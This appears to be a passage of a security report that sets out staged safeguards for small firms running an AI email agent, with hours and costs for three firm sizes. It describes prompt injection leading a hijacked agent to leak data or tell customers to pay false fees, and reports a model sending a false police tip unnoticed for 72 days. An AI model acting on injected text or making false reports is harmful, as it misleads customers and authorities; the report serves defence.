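On the first day, the owner sets the agent to save drafts only, turns off refunds and deletions, and disconnects every mailbox, folder and tool it doesn't need. The owner and a deputy then each practise stopping the agent. These steps take three hours, require no programming, and prevent the agent from sending anything or moving money. Drafts can still leak customer data through their text or through an image hosted elsewhere.

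Draft mode is safe but slow. At up to five hours of checking a day, the shop has a strong reason to finish the first week's work, which takes ten hours:

- separate accounts and narrow keys for the agent;
- lookups limited to the verified sender's orders;
- replies only to that sender;
- no passwords or keys in the shared drive.

Once an employee has tested these limits, the agent can send ordinary replies itself. This saves enough time to make up for the ten hours within a few working days.

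The refund check can wait until the first month because the agent can't issue refunds before then. An owner who won't turn refunds off for even a few weeks should build the check in the first week. During the check's trial run, an employee still pays every refund and compares each decision with the check's. After that, approval is needed only for large refunds and for address changes and cancellations on expensive orders. The register and the first test with planted instructions bring the month's work to 12 hours.

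The reader without tools, the alerts, the invented customers and a full shutdown and restore drill come in the first quarter and take another 12 hours. The reader can wait until then because the shop's earlier limits leave less for it to prevent. It would come sooner if the agent could take actions that fixed rules can't check well.

Upkeep then takes about two and a half hours a month, most of it spent reading ten replies a day.

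### Three sizes of firm

| When | Sole trader with an off-the-shelf assistant | The shop | 150-person firm with a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before connecting | Multifactor login, updates, a restored backup (2 hours) | The same for 15 people (6 hours) | The same, plus a search for agents that staff have already connected (20 hours) |
| First day | Drafts only, one mailbox, find the off switch (1 hour) | Drafts only, refunds off, spare access removed, shutdown practised (3 hours) | The same for each agent, most powerful first, with a named owner for each (8 hours) |
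| First week | Check how the vendor stores, shares and trains on data (1 hour) | Separate accounts, one customer's records, fixed recipients (10 hours) | The same in code, plus a list of permitted network destinations (40 hours) |
| First month | Two test emails with planted instructions (half an hour) | Refund check, approval, register, first test (12 hours) | Refund check, reader without tools, automatic tests after each change (80 hours) |
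| First quarter | Remove unused connected apps (half an hour) | Reader without tools, alerts, restore drill (12 hours) | Sandbox, central logs, someone on call, a trial of monitoring products (80 hours) |
| Total | 5 hours | 43 hours | 228 hours |

About 82% of the 34.8 million small businesses in the United States have no employees besides their owners, according to Help Net Security, so the sole trader's column applies to more firms than the other two. A sole trader who receives ten emails a day can check every draft in 15 minutes and never needs to leave draft mode. Staying in draft mode makes the refund program and most of the alerts unnecessary. The weak point is the lack of a deputy, and the simplest remedy is to pause the assistant during holidays and illness. NIST also recommends a paper list of people to contact in an incident, which a sole trader especially needs because no colleague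 will remember the numbers.

In a firm of 150 people, the search for existing agents comes first, because several departments may have connected their own. Approval can also become less reliable as requests increase. If the firm gets ten times as much email as the shop, it has 60 large refunds a day to review instead of six. One employee would need only half an hour to review them, but in the Claude Code test people refused very few dangerous requests after the first 50. Three employees reviewing 20 each should do better.

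A firm with a developer can follow at least some of the NCSC's advice on sandboxes and networks. The total is nearly six weeks of one person's work, and the firm should compare the cost of that time with the cost of a product that already has these controls.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies want agents to do only low-risk, non-sensitive work, so they would have a business choose the agent's tasks before it turns to any of the columns. The NCSC's own guidance of May 2026 is milder. The NCSC advises businesses to "start small", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, and sees the benefits mainly in repetitive, well-understood and low-risk tasks. The shop would therefore let the agent send answers to delivery questions before it handles damage claims.

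### The case for filters

The Cyber Readiness Institute ranks filters fourth, while this report ranks them last. The best argument for moving them up is that they take no staff time and protect against harm that access limits don't prevent. For example, a refund cap doesn't stop a hijacked agent from telling a customer to pay a false delivery fee. A sole trader's assistant may also have no settings for limiting access, which would make a filter one of the few protections available.

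The owner should turn on any filter that comes free with the product on the first day. Filters that cost extra should come late, as should any plan that relies on filters. Turner reports that the NCSC considers built-in safeguards a baseline that attackers may bypass.

Whether a paid filter is worth buying depends on how often attacks succeed. Suppose one costs $600 a year and halves the number of successful attacks. With both limits in place and 0.1% of attacks succeeding, the filter prevents $100 in losses a year, which is less than its price. With a weaker model that fails 2.87% of the time, the rate implied by GPT-6 Sol's score, it prevents about $2,900. An owner who can't find out which model the vendor uses has a better case for buying a filter.

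### The case for certificates

The Cyber Readiness Institute calls SOC 2 the "gold standard" and tells buyers to verify that a vendor has SOC 2 Type II, an independent audit of whether security controls actually operate. This check takes five minutes and belongs before the purchase. It matters less than the earlier measures because a certified product can still let an agent refund the whole payment account.

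A certificate can't rule out a breach either. More than 1,000 charities and other organisations use Beacon's customer database, which was breached in August 2026. ICAEW reports that someone used compromised credentials and probably downloaded a copy of the database from backups. Beacon's website listed both ISO 27001, an international security standard, and Cyber Essentials Plus, the stricter version of a UK government scheme. One case doesn't show how often certified vendors are breached compared with uncertified ones, so a certificate is still a reasonable way to choose between two otherwise similar products.

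Certifying the firm itself is a stronger candidate for early adoption, at least in the UK. techUK's *Government launches package to support SMEs with cyber resilience* (2026) describes a 75% discount on new Cyber Essentials certificates until the end of March 2027, or until the money runs out. Entrepreneur UK gives the reduced price as £80 to £125 plus VAT. Firms with a turnover below £20 million that certify the whole organisation may also get cyber insurance, and a certificate can help them win government contracts.

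At that price, a British shop should apply in its first quarter. The scheme covers the ordinary controls that the shop needs anyway, so the first six hours already include much of the work. But applying shouldn't delay the first day's changes to the agent, which reduce the possible loss much more.

### The case for paid monitoring

Agents can do harm for months before anyone notices. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* cites a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. Its author, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends watching the systems an agent acts on. Darktrace, which sells monitoring, argues in *AI agents securing the path from intent to action* that after approving an agent, a business still has to understand how it behaves in use.

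Their point about time is sound, but Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, warned after the summer's incidents that relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Monitoring also needs someone to respond. In Professional Security's article, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx calls monitoring an agent like a user "the part nobody budgets for".

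Products that block an agent's actions before they run are better candidates for early adoption. FIOR, a UK company, sells a gateway that checks an agent's identity and permissions before each action. According to Biometric Update, the security firm NCC Group assessed 72 claims about the gateway and found none unmet, though it had one doubt, about accessibility. The assessment is meant for enterprise and government buyers.

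Such a gateway could save the 150-person firm several weeks of development and apply the same rules to every department's agents. The shop has only one agent, which the order system's own log and five alerts already cover. A $100-a-month subscription would cost the shop six times the $200 a year it still expects to lose to injections. That comparison leaves out stolen keys, which an attacker can use without an injection, so the shop should reconsider if its order system can't raise an alert when someone copies records in bulk.
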